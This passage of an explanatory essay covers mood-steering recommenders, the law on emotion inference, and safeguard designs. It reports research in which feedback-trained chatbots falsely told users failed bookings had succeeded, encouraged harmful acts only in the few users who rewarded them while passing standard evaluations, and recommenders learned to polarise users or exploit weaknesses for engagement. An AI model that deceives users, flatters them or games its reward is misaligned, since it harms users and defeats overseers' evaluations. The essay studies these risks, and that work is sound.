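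The team also built a toy model of a news recommender. Seeing an article made simulated users more interested in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. In 20 runs, the second layer made the system better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. The second layer increased the drift only among systems that were more than 60 percent accurate.

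Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into their simulation, so it can't show that real users would change in the same way. It does show that the training method can enlarge a shift even when the target stays the same. A company would be adding a similar second layer by hand if it ran several versions of a recommender for a month and kept the one with the happiest remaining users.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

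In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that learns to change individual users. They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. To detect it, they compare the policy a system has learned with the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on what people want. If the two policies differ, the system is exploiting its influence.

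Their simulated system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for every click. It trains on five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
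| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can harden people's opinions.

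The system learned a strategy with three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics, mostly by trying left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user was now much keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist alone, because nothing it showed could change the centrist's preferences. It also used the strategy on four users who were not part of its training.

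The strategy gains clicks only if people change easily enough. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking by exactly 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts, with no tampering, would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first would raise the chance to the maximum of 0.75, for a total of 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks. With a factor of 1.02, even one opposing post would lose more clicks than it gained over the session.

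In the simulation, tampering brought little extra reward. A crude policy that picked sources at random for ten recommendations and then stuck with the most successful one earned a similar total. Still, training repeatedly led to the policy that polarised people.

### A bonus for every rescue

A system could likewise worsen a person's mood and then be rewarded for improving it. A recovery bonus adds 1 to the system's reward for every recovery and subtracts nothing for a relapse, so the system gets more reward from a person who keeps relapsing than from one who recovers for good.

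Suppose Mara can be in a bad state, worth 0, or a good state, worth 1. The table compares the bonus with a reward equal to the value of her new state minus the value of her old one.

| Mara's eight days | Total recovery bonus | Total difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, then good for seven days | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, good, bad, good, bad, good, bad, good | 4 | 1 |

Under the bonus, the system earns 4 when a person has four bad spells and is rescued from each, but only 1 when the person makes a lasting recovery. Discounting hardly helps, since the four rescues still earn 3.45 with a discount factor (γ) of 0.95.

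Under the difference reward, each relapse earns −1 and cancels the reward for a rescue, so the system gains nothing by making Mara relapse so that it can rescue her again. With the same discount, the cycle of four rescues earns slightly less than the lasting recovery, 0.87 compared with 1.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into a version of this problem in 1998 while training a system to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

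The difference reward works only if the system counts every drop in mood. Suppose the headband records Mara's mood only in the evenings, and she starts each evening at −0.4 and ends it at 0.6. If the system calculates the difference separately for each evening, it earns 1.0 every time, because her overnight decline is never counted. It would earn nothing from someone who stayed at 0.6 all week. To fix this, designers would have to include the change in mood between the end of one session and the start of the next.

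ESMR uses a recovery bonus with no penalty for relapse, but its learning agent takes over only after three consecutive days of negative or neutral mood. This rule blocks the simplest form of cycling, since the agent can't upset a happy user while the ordinary engagement model is running. It also limits how often cycling can happen. If every recovery ends the agent's turn, the user must have three more negative or neutral days before the next one, which allows at most seven recoveries in 30 days.

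Neutral moods create a loophole, because a move from negative to neutral earns the bonus and neutral days also count towards keeping the agent in control. An agent that took over on day 4 could move the person back and forth between the two moods and collect 14 bonuses by day 30. How much this matters depends on which emotions count as neutral. Jain and colleagues describe disappointment as one of the more neutral emotions in one passage and as a vulnerable state in another.

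This analysis concerns the reward, not what ESMR did. In the simulation, far fewer users swung repeatedly between strongly positive and strongly negative moods under ESMR than under the engagement model. That measure wouldn't detect cycling between negative and neutral moods, but there is no evidence that this occurred. The engagement part of the reward might also prevent cycling from increasing the total reward.

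### How far feeds move feelings

These strategies matter only if recommendations can change people's feelings. In the best-known test, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. It hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another, then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014.

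When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. Words are also an imperfect sign of feeling, since people may write less cheerfully just to fit in with gloomy friends.

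The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook hadn't told users about it. Kramer and his co-authors treated agreement to the company's data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern, saying the work may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. A mood-steering recommender would raise the same issue continually, because it has to keep trying different items on people to learn how they react.

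The later feed experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues detected no lasting change in how people felt. But unlike a closed loop, none of those feeds learned which posts affected a particular person most.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots trained to earn users' approval provide more direct evidence of learned exploitation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

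The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and rarely misbehaved at first. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted encouragement. In another test, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

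The team then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before training. A check on average behaviour could easily miss harm that falls on so few people.

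Filtering the training data had mixed results. In the booking test, a second model removed harmful conversations before training. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

None of this required long-term planning. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and experiments with up to ten turns didn't produce significantly more harm, probably because the training became unstable. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they tested no real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their experiments therefore show what training can produce when some people reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how often that happens.

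A milder case involved real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

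Before the launch, a small group of users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model planned ahead or singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so the ratings may not be the only cause of the problem.

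Readings from valence sensors are harder to learn from than these ratings. A thumbs-up is a judgement about one answer, whereas a body signal also reflects the person's lunch, the room and the noise next door. Measuring valence also wouldn't have prevented the false bookings. Someone who hears that their flight is booked feels relieved, and a system that measured only that moment would reward the lie. To avoid this, it would have to connect the reading to the passenger's dismay at the airport weeks later.

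### What body signals would add

Someone wearing a headband that measures their reactions can't easily withhold one, except by taking the headband off, whereas someone who notices that a chatbot is flattering them can choose not to press the button that rates its reply highly. If Mara despises a sentimental advert but tears up anyway, the system may learn that the advert works on her.

Sensors also give a system many more chances to learn. Kuaishou's viewers rarely answer its survey, whereas EE-Motion updates its estimate of a listener's mood several times a second. Successive readings overlap and are very noisy, so they aren't as informative as thousands of independent answers, but over a few months a system could learn a good deal from them about how one person reacts.

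Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what a system might do with such knowledge. Each day a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's preferences, and five describe how well it exploits weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

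e^(−*r* − *w*)

where *r* is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *w* is the squared distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100*r*, so it depends only on preferences. A negative number means the user would have been better off doing something else.

Suppose one video has *r* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.6, and another has *r* = 0.15 and *w* = 0.05. The user would gain 5 from the first and lose 5 from the second. But the user has a 52 percent chance of finishing the first and an 82 percent chance of finishing the second, so a system that maximises completed views picks the harmful one.

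| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and weaknesses, maximises completed views | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Always picks the video the user would prefer | About 46% | About +3 |

In the simulation, a system that started out knowing only the user's preferences did less harm at first, then became more harmful as it learned the user's weaknesses from what they watched. The simulation's formula guarantees that tricks work, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't measure its size. The simulation also treats weaknesses as fixed, though a person's resistance to a sales pitch may vary from hour to hour.

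Body signals could help a seller find the times when someone is easiest to persuade. Suppose a shop learns that Mara buys most readily late at night, when her measured valence has been low for an hour. It could wait for such a moment to show her an expensive coat. The headband would pick up a low mood that she might be able to hide from a shop assistant. Buying the coat might even cheer her up briefly, so a system that targeted valence could also reward the sale.

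A planning system would also have an incentive to cause such moments. The example is hypothetical, and the shop could instead use the same readings to protect Mara by holding back its offers when she was upset. Its choice would depend mainly on its target and on what she had agreed to.

### Small effects and short horizons

Sceptics can reply that simulations of this kind assume what they need to show. Krueger and colleagues programmed users' interests to follow the recommendations, and Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed opposing posts to polarise people. In practice, it is hard to change someone's tastes, and the gain from doing so may be too small to distinguish from random variation. A system can usually gain far more by finding things the person already likes. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate people's preferences in practice.

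Many recommenders have also optimised only for a person's immediate response, which gives them little incentive to change that person over time. If such a system promotes extreme videos, the simplest explanation is that people click on them now. The results don't show that the system selects these videos to make people more extreme, although they may have that effect.

The point about planning is weaker than it used to be, because companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that learn to increase long-term engagement. A short planning horizon isn't a complete safeguard either. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-term system drove users' preferences towards a single spot, and the short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to exploit people within one or two turns.

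The sceptics' best evidence is that people's moods have changed little in real experiments. Even the office music player, which chose songs to suit each listener's body, shifted average mood only slightly. A system with such weak control over mood could not easily cause repeated relapses and rescues in most people.

However, averages can hide a larger effect on a few people. If a feed lowered the mood of 2 percent of its users by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, which is within the range of the effects in the Facebook experiment. The average would fall by the same amount if everyone felt very slightly worse, so researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly to tell the two cases apart.

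## What the law says about inferring and using feelings

Suppose a company sells Mara a music app that uses data from an EEG headband and a watch to choose music that should raise her measured valence. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States bans such an app for private use. In the EU, the company must tell her that software is inferring her emotions, and stricter duties will follow in December 2027. In the US, her rights depend mainly on which state she lives in, and some states protect her brain signals but probably not her pulse.

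### Why the app counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list EEG and heartbeats among the sources of such data. They give the example of a smartwatch that monitors the wearer's mood from signals such as voice and heart rate and suggests ways to feel better, which counts as emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the results. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but this example is very close to Mara's app.

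The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A company that promises to make people feel better would find it hard to rely on this exclusion by arguing that it measures relaxation. The European Commission reads "emotions" broadly and warns companies against avoiding the rules by calling an emotion an attitude.

Poor accuracy doesn't exempt a system from the definition either, because the definition depends on what the system is for. A company that sold a headband like EE-Motion's as a mood improver probably couldn't avoid the definition by calling its scores proxies, as EE-Motion's designers do.

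The draft treats typing rhythm as biometric data, so a recommender that inferred a listener's emotions from keystrokes would be covered. *Words to Waves*, which estimates mood from the meaning of a typed sentence, probably would not be, although the sentence may reveal far more than the typing rhythm.

### What the company must do, and when

Emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban are high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but never those that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating things like people's preferences or behaviour. Mara's app does this with every song, so it can't be exempt.

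Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but a company whose software barely beat chance on new users would have to disclose that. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has moved the date to 2 December 2027, as heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports.

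| AI Act rule | Consequence for the app | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | No sales to employers or schools as a mood improver | February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | Notice before the first reading | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | Risk management, documentation, oversight, stated accuracy | 2 December 2027 |

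The duty to inform falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that decides what a system is for and how to use it. If the company runs the app as a service, the company is the deployer. Mara isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the notice must reach everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. One example is a pop-up, shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

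The company's notice has to tell people that the system is operating, but the AI Act doesn't require the company to explain why. "This app infers your emotions from your headband and watch" would probably be enough, even though it doesn't mention maximising valence. Mara would have to learn the purpose from a separate notice required by data protection law. The European Commission also stresses that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

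### The ban at work and in education

The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* justify this partly by the weak position of workers and students, who may find it hard to refuse. They also list wellbeing applications for "making workers happier" as a use of emotion recognition, so a product isn't exempt just because it is meant to improve wellbeing.

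Van der Zwaag tested a mood-steering music player on office workers. The EU AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but an employer that installed a commercial version to keep staff cheerful would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

It is less clear whether the ban applies if Mara wears her own headband at her desk. The ban covers "the areas of workplace and education institutions", which could include her. But if her employer isn't involved and never sees the data, the main reason for the ban doesn't apply.

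### The ban on harmful manipulation

The ban on manipulation applies only if a company markets or uses an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The resulting behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

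Some of the European Commission's examples of banned manipulation come close to a mood-steering recommender. One is background audio that alters people's moods, for instance by making them anxious, and influences their behaviour enough to cause significant harm. Another is a game controlled by headgear that detects brain activity, in which AI secretly trains players to reveal intimate information. The ban also covers unintended manipulation, including techniques a system learns in training. A company therefore couldn't defend a harmful policy by saying that the software had learned it without being designed to.

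The condition about decisions leaves a gap. Suppose the app learned to make Mara miserable because it was then rewarded for cheering her up. She would suffer, but the ban would apply only if the app also distorted one of her decisions, such as whether to keep listening, and significant harm followed.

The bans would probably not cover the hypothetical shop that waits until Mara is in a low mood to sell her a coat, as well. Buying one unwise coat is unlikely to count as significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which an ordinary low mood is not. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Ordinary consumer law still applies and might be a better basis for a complaint.

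### Data protection and the Digital Services Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, the data must identify a particular person or confirm their identity, or make it possible to do so. Mara's EEG is therefore biometric data under the AI Act, but usually not under the GDPR if the app uses it only to estimate her mood.

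The GDPR gives special protection to health data, including information about mental health. A valence score of 0.7 for one song probably doesn't qualify, but six months of unusually low scores might, since they could suggest depression. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The case involved the name of an official's spouse, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

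The company's safest course is to get Mara's explicit consent, which she can withdraw at any time. It must also tell her what it will use the data for, and it can't reuse them for an incompatible purpose. If she agreed to let the app choose her music, the company couldn't simply pass her low moods to the shop with the coat. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that a system the AI Act doesn't prohibit may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

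The EU's Digital Services Act has rules for recommender systems, but they may not apply to this app. Online platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those criteria. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling, and assess risks such as serious harm to people's mental wellbeing.

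This law defines an online platform as a service that stores material for its users and distributes it to the public. An app that streams a licensed music catalogue probably isn't one, and small companies are generally exempt from the duty to explain. If a very large video platform adopted the same headband, it would have to disclose that measured mood drives its ranking, and Mara could switch to a version that ignored her mood.

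### Neural data in the United States

The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including in the use of neural data, but must judge each case separately. If the company promised to keep Mara's readings private and then sold them, the commission could intervene. It would find it much harder to act against a company that described its practices honestly in a notice, even if nobody read the notice.

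Several states have added neural data to their privacy laws. Only some of their definitions include the peripheral nervous system (the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord) as well as the central one.

| State and year of law | What counts as neural data | Headband EEG | Heart rate from a watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Measured activity of either system, protected if used for identification | Probably outside | Probably outside |
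| California, 2024 | Measured activity of either system, unless inferred from non-neural information | Covered | Probably outside |
| Montana, 2025 | Measured activity of either system, but not physical effects such as breathing rate | Covered | Probably outside |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Measured activity of the central system only | Covered | Outside |

Colorado's law protects neural data only if someone uses or intends to use them for identification. The app uses Mara's EEG to pick songs, so the law doesn't protect her data here, which is surprising because it is known for protecting brain data.

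Heart rate arguably falls within the broader definitions, because peripheral nerves help to control the heart. But the watch detects pulses of blood, and any conclusion about Mara's nerves is an inference from those pulses. California's definition excludes such inferences.

Some state laws protect heart rate data. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers vital signs and health information that a company infers from other data. California counts inferences about a person's psychological tendencies as personal information, though not automatically as sensitive information. A valence score calculated from Mara's pulse would therefore have some protection in California, but possibly less than the EEG.

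CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that a California bill to restrict how employers use brain data had cleared the state Assembly by August. The bill concerns employers, so it would not govern an app that Mara bought for herself, even if it became law.

### Whether brain data need their own law

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) calls legal protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient. Many definitions of neural data leave out the peripheral nervous system, and companies can learn about people's minds from data that have nothing to do with nerves.

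Kong and colleagues' results support this, because the video revealed more about viewers' feelings than their brain signals did. A law that protected only brain signals would not cover the more informative data.

Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, extends the argument to consent. Privacy laws usually require companies to say what data they collect, then let people agree or refuse. But people can't assess what software might later infer from the data. Solove's main example is the retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The customers had no idea that the purchases they knowingly disclosed could reveal a pregnancy.

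Mara's position is better in one respect. She signed up for the valence estimate, so she can give meaningful consent to that inference if the company explains it properly. It is harder for her to consent to whatever else months of brain and heart readings might reveal, such as an illness or a drinking problem, because a notice can't list inferences that nobody yet knows how to make.

Supporters of special protection for neural data can accept much of this and still want the law to start with brain data. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that Jared Genser, outside counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, recommends treating both neural data and the inferences drawn from them as sensitive from the start. That would cover a valence score from the headband but not one from the watch. With a specific rule, companies also know in advance what they must do.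 In earlier work, Solove argued that the law should focus on how companies use data and the harm or risk that results. That approach fits the problem better but leaves more to the judgement of regulators and courts.

The two approaches are compatible, since a state could protect EEG data now and regulate harmful inferences from any source later. The danger is that legislators will stop after passing the first law.

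A law about brain data could miss devices that infer emotions from other signals, such as one Meta has patented. Toohey (2026), in *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*, describes a device that would record sound continuously and estimate the wearer's emotions from cues such as sighs and laughter. Its stated purpose is to improve workout suggestions. It would also log the wearer's location, nearby objects and when they take medication. The software would also analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing, according to MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026).

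This patent shows commercial interest in recommending by estimated feeling, with a microphone instead of a headband, though companies patent many things they never build. The recordings would probably fall outside all four state definitions of neural data, but inferring emotions from a voice counts as emotion recognition under the AI Act. If the software also analysed the people around the wearer, they would be entitled to notice too, and it is hard to see how a small wearable could provide it.

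### Regulating the loop as well as the data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on brain data in October 2026. It draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies broadly sort their data into four types: physiological, non-physiological, inferred and ancillary (such as details about the device). For Mara's app, the EEG would be physiological data and the valence score would be inferred data.

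LaCasse reports that the paper recommends clearer rules on how to classify brain data and who is responsible for it, along with common standards, secure sharing and international cooperation. An OECD analyst said a single set of rules for every use was unlikely to work. The companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities, which struck Genser. The makers of a music app might deal with neither if they thought of it as entertainment.

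The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, wants regulators to look beyond data. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers whole systems of devices, models, cloud services and business practices. The group argues that these systems differ from conventional digital ones because they may be able to infer hidden mental states, personalise their influence and shape people's thinking through continuous feedback loops.

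This comes closest to the concern about a recommender that changes its user. Mara could consent to every reading, and the company could store them all securely, while the app gradually trained her to prefer whatever music raised her score most easily. A regulator who checked only how the company collected and shared data would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the regulator would have to examine the reward and how the app's recommendation policy affected people over several months.

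The group acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed, and says rules should be proportionate to both present abilities and plausible future ones. Current headbands struggle to tell pleasure from anxiety, which is a reason not to regulate them as mind-reading devices but doesn't justify letting companies sell them that way.

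## Designs that limit the risks

The EU's coming rules leave most of the design of Mara's app to the company that makes it. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, and the evidence for them comes from ordinary recommenders, small trials and simulations.

### Letting the person set the goal

The simplest safeguard is to let the listener choose the mood. The affective music player, which selects music using skin readings, can work this way. According to the University of Groningen's *Affective music player is perfect DJ* (2012), a listener who wants to stay melancholy gets a mix of melancholy music. The university says drivers who tried a prototype became calmer when they asked for calm, though it gives no figures. EE-Motion lets listeners choose a mood by dragging a cursor, without a sensor.

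Letting listeners choose the mood they want answers much of the objection that pleasant feeling may be the wrong aim. A widower who wants to grieve can ask for sad songs. Choosing a mood also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the player uses the link between skin temperature and mood in reverse, someone who asked for calm and feels tense can tell that something is wrong.

However, choosing the goal doesn't limit how the system reaches it. An app that earns a bonus for every recovery could still upset Mara first and then calm her down as requested.

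Most people may also never choose. Companies at a 2020 workshop told Partnership on AI that only 1 or 2 percent of their users ever adjust a control. Stray, Halevy and colleagues add in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that many people don't know the controls exist, and that feeling in control is different from being in control. In one experiment they cite, people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, even though the controls had random effects. So the default goal matters a great deal. If an app asked for a mood at the start of each session, many people would probably tap the first option.

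EE-Motion also deletes its readings after each session. This stops the system from slowly learning a person's weaknesses, but then nobody can compare this month's readings with how the person says they feel next month.

### Using valence as an alarm

A recommender could choose items by stated preference and use measured valence only to detect trouble. If Mara's readings stayed far below her usual level for half an hour, the app would ask whether she wanted something different. A loose electrode would cause a needless question instead of a bad recommendation. The system would also have no incentive to change her tastes or moods, because valence would not be part of its reward.

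Most of the alarms would probably be false. Suppose Mara is distressed in 2 percent of half-hours, and the alarm goes off in 70 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Over 1,000 half-hours, it would go off correctly 14 times and falsely 98 times, or about one false alarm every five hours of listening. That rate may be tolerable if the app only asks a question, but not if it alerts a relative.

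The company would also have to keep people's responses to the alarm out of the recommender's training data. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting, between 1 and 5 a.m., clips of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest. In the randomly chosen group that received the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent that week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

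Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. The reminders revealed that demand, and the recommender learned from it. A message asking Mara if she is all right could likewise teach the app what she plays when she is sad.

### Mixing valence with other aims

Large recommenders usually rank items by a weighted sum of several predictions, such as the chances that a person will share an item or watch it to the end. Valence could be one more term:

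score = *a* × stated preference + *b* × predicted valence − *c* × estimated harm

This example uses the first predictions for two of Mara's films, with her predicted ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and adds an invented compilation of prank videos. Estimated harm is the predicted chance that, the next day, she will regret watching.

| Item | Stated preference | Predicted valence | Estimated harm |
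|---|---|---|---|
| *The Salt House* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Otter River* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Prank compilation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Each set of weights produces a different winner.

| Weights (*a*, *b*, *c*) | *The Salt House* | *Otter River* | Prank compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.8** |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | **1.1** | 0.7 |
| 2, 1, 1 | **1.8** | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The choice of scale matters as much as the weights. If the designer left the ratings on their original 1-to-5 scale, *The Salt House* would win even with all three weights at 1, because ratings would count four times as much.

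Mixing reduces the effect of sensor errors but doesn't remove it. With the last set of weights, an error of 0.3 in the predicted valence of *Otter River* would be enough to put it first. The harm estimate is also a proxy, and it would be too low if people didn't report regret because they dislike admitting it.

Product teams usually choose the metrics, but Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe alternatives. In one project, the people affected helped design a ranking that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Another project, at Twitter, estimated the value of likes, shares and other actions from how they related to use of the rarely used "see less often" button. Someone still had to decide that the button was the best evidence of what people don't value.

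It would be reasonable to let Mara set *a* and *b* in her app. It is harder to decide who should set the harm weight. If users could set it to zero, it would protect only those who already wanted protection, but a company that set it very high would overrule people's choices about how to spend their evenings. Stray, Halevy and colleagues raise the case of someone with an eating disorder who asks for diet videos, and leave open whether a platform should refuse.

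### A ceiling on harm

In a weighted sum, enough pleasure can outweigh any given harm. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a ceiling instead. Their framework, Responsible Reinforcement Learning, is for sensitive uses such as mental health apps. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

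expected total cost ≤ *d*

The cost covers things like distress and unsafe suggestions, and *d* is a limit that someone sets in advance. The reward combines engagement with "emotional alignment", minus a penalty for safety violations. During training, a multiplier λ determines how heavily the cost counts against the reward:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − *d*)

If the limit is 2, the measured cost is 5 and the step size η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.3, which makes high-cost choices less attractive in the next round. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

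The framework is conceptual. Keerthana and Gupta outline a simulation and the systems they would compare, but report no results. They also say that guaranteeing safety while a system is still learning remains hard. This is a serious problem for a mood app, because it may have to upset some people to learn what upsets them.

The measure of emotional alignment may also need changing. It counts how often the user's emotional state and the system's action have the same sign, positive or negative, so it could reward the system for making gloomy suggestions to users who feel low.

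The ceiling also applies only to an average, so it can miss severe harm to a few people. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Singh and others that focuses on the users with the highest share of unhealthy items. It reduced that share both for those users and on average.

### Limiting how far tastes shift

A limit on harm wouldn't stop an app from giving a user a taste for prank videos unless someone had classed new tastes as harmful. Carroll and colleagues (2022) address this problem by predicting, before a company releases a recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

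The researchers first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model learns to estimate each person's preferences and how those preferences change. The researchers then use it to simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a new recommender, and compare the results with changes they consider safe. An earlier version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), calls this baseline a "safe policy", meaning a region within which the designers believe the system behaves safely.

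The 2022 paper uses two baselines: the preferences a person started with, and those they would develop with a recommender that chose at random. The team calls the changes under random recommendations natural shifts. The penalised system's reward gives equal weight to how much the person values an item now, how much they would have valued it with their original preferences, and how much they would have valued it after natural shifts.

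In the earlier example, dramas gave Mara a valence of 0.3 per evening, while pranks gave her 0.1 at first and 0.5 once she had acquired the taste. Suppose random recommendations would have left her at 0.15 for pranks and still at 0.3 for dramas. An evening of pranks now scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.75 and an evening of dramas scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the system no longer gains by changing her taste.

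Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the value of each recommender's choices under the three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
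| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement by changing people's preferences so that they valued its choices. Judged by their original preferences, those choices had slightly negative value. The penalty fixed this but cut the system's engagement by about 30 percent, a reduction the paper describes as slight. Some of the rise in the total was guaranteed, because the penalised system was trained on the same three measures.

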